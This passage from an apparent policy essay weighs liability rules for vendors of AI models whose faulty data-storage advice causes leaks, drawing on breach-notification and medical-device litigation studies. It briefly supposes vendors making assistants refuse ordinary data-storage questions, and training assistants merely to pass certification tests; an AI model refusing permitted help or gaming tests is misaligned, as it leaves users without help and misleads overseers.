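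Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, looked at the breaches themselves from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or of records exposed, even in states that let people sue. Identity theft fell in the early years, but not over the whole period. This is fairly strong evidence against a large improvement in security, but as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out earlier, notification laws make more breaches public, so better reporting could hide a real fall.

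Bad publicity may also cost companies less than legislators expected. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines Home Depot, a US home-improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. It compares 188 stores that had a competing Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, over 20 weeks. If angry customers had switched to Lowe's, sales at the first group should have fallen. The study found no such decline in sales or visits, though the margin of error was wide for sales, at roughly 18% either way, compared with about 6% for visits.

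If customers do not leave a shop that has lost their card numbers, they are even less likely to punish an AI vendor they have never heard of. The travel company could still switch suppliers, but it would need to know that other assistants were safer.

#### Product liability and medical devices

Evidence from medical devices shows that liability can make products safer but can also make companies withdraw. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Their data included 37 groups of lawsuits against 16 of them, covering 215,483 cases. Companies introduced about 40% fewer new products in the category concerned while they faced lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years.

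The decline ended soon after the lawsuits did, and it did not spread to the company's other products or reduce its patenting. Devices that companies introduced after the litigation had fewer reports of harm, and the reported harm was less severe. Patients may have been better off without some of the lost products, so the 40% is not a simple measure of damage to innovation.

An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), found a more worrying effect on suppliers. Large companies such as DuPont supplied the plastics and silicone used in medical implants. When Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, patients sued DuPont because it had money. Suppliers then became reluctant to sell to any implant maker, since the implant market was a small part of their business and carried a large legal risk.

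Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products directly involved in the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants is a less likely cause. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall noticeably.

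In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before counting any benefit from greater safety.

Limiting liability can also reduce innovation. Another study by the same researchers, summarised by the Cato Institute, compared US states that limited medical-malpractice claims between 1985 and 2005 with those that did not. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that device patents fell by 14% in states with such limits. This is probably because doctors who face fewer claims have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. Similarly, a travel company that faces no claims has little reason to pay for a safer assistant.

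#### How well the evidence transfers

The device studies probably overstate how much liability would change an AI assistant. A failed implant causes a serious injury that a patient can trace to a product, while a passport holder may never know that an assistant was involved and may have a claim worth only €100. Litigation might also slow assistants' development for less time, because a vendor can update a hosted assistant in days, whereas a new medical device takes years.

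The implant study is the better guide to the risk of withdrawal, and Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where suppliers could withdraw in the same way. Like DuPont, a large AI vendor sells a general product to many industries and can stop selling to a risky industry at little cost. But the assistant's vendor controls the advice, whereas DuPont did not design the jaw implants. A company that only supplies the underlying language model to another vendor is more like DuPont.

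### Proposals for reform

#### Making vendors liable

The simplest reform would let data subjects claim compensation from the vendor when its assistant's defective advice exposes their data. In the worked example, this makes the redesign worthwhile even if only a tenth of the harm leads to claims.

Making vendors liable could lead them to withdraw useful advice, as suppliers withdrew from implants, and could lead customers to neglect their own security because someone else would pay. Legislators can limit both problems. They could keep the travel company's existing duties under the GDPR, so that it still had to block public folders. They could also make the vendor liable only for a defect, such as a tendency to recommend public access when narrower access would work, and not for every wrong answer. The 1998 exemption for implant suppliers offers a sensible boundary, because it did not protect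 companies that helped to design the product.

#### Sharing liability

Under shared liability, each company would owe a share of the loss based on its responsibility. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that if several parties can reduce the harm, a rule that exempts any of them from liability encourages that party to do too little.

A judge or jury may find it hard to choose the percentages. In the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, many participants moved at least part of the AI's share of the blame to its user or the victim. Some may fear instead that jurors will blame the vendor because it is rich, but Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found no support for a simple version of that theory.

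The percentages may not need to be very accurate to improve the assistant. In the worked example, if people claim for all the harm and the deployer does no review, any vendor share above about 3% makes the redesign worth its cost. If people claim for only a tenth of the harm, the vendor's share has to exceed about 28%. The contractual cap is a more serious obstacle, so shared liability would need either a higher minimum cap or a direct claim for victims.

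#### Safe harbours for tested assistants

A safe harbour would reduce a vendor's liability if its assistant passed an independent test, for example of its advice on data storage and access. This could reassure vendors that might otherwise make their assistants refuse questions on these topics. Existing state safe harbours protect companies that follow a security standard, but they were not written to test an assistant's answers.

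*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a related system for deployers of AI agents. A deployer's liability would be capped at a sum it had put up in advance as long as the agent stayed within approved limits, and uncapped if the agent went outside them. The design is theoretical and meant for agents that act, but the same principle could apply to an assistant that gives advice.

Vendors might train their assistants to pass the test and then stop improving them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against complete immunity in exchange for a certificate. Some medical devices have similar protection. In 2008 the US Supreme Court largely barred state product-liability lawsuits over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over these devices then fell, which avoided the usual slowdown in new products. This supports the argument about innovation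 but does not show that the protected devices became safer.

A partial safe harbour would avoid much of the problem. If passing the test limited liability to €600,000 per leak instead of removing it, the redesign would still save the vendor €7,200 a year, well above its €1,000 cost. The protection should end if the vendor knows about a dangerous fault and does not fix it. The vendor should also have to repeat the test after any major change to the model.

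#### Reporting incidents

The law could also require companies to report when an assistant's advice contributed to a breach, naming the product and describing what it recommended. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains why companies may report too little voluntarily. A deployer that checks an AI system's work pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other companies, which learn from what it finds. If the travel company reported its leak, thousands of the product's other customers could check whether their assistants gave the same advice.

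Companies will object that their reports could become evidence against them. That risk could make them investigate less thoroughly, and Galasso and Luo's work suggests that the concern is justified. They compared public reports of harm from medical devices with reports that US regulators had kept in a hidden database, and found that public information significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. Kesari's results also give a reason not to collect too many reports, since laws that required notice of low-risk breaches were associated with more identity theft.

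*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends voluntary, anonymous reports to a government database, which would publish general trends and advice. This would protect companies that report, but customers could not use the database to compare assistants unless it named the products. A better compromise would keep the deployer's name confidential but publish the assistant's name once several independent reports described the same fault. Courts should still be able to obtain the original conversation and access logs, so that a company could not hide evidence by putting it in a report.

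Published counts of incidents would need to be read with care, because a popular assistant will have more of them even if it is safer. But along with independent tests that put the same questions to different assistants, they would help customers see the difference in safety that is worth €36,000 a year in the worked example. A vendor could then charge for a safer design even if liability law stayed the same.
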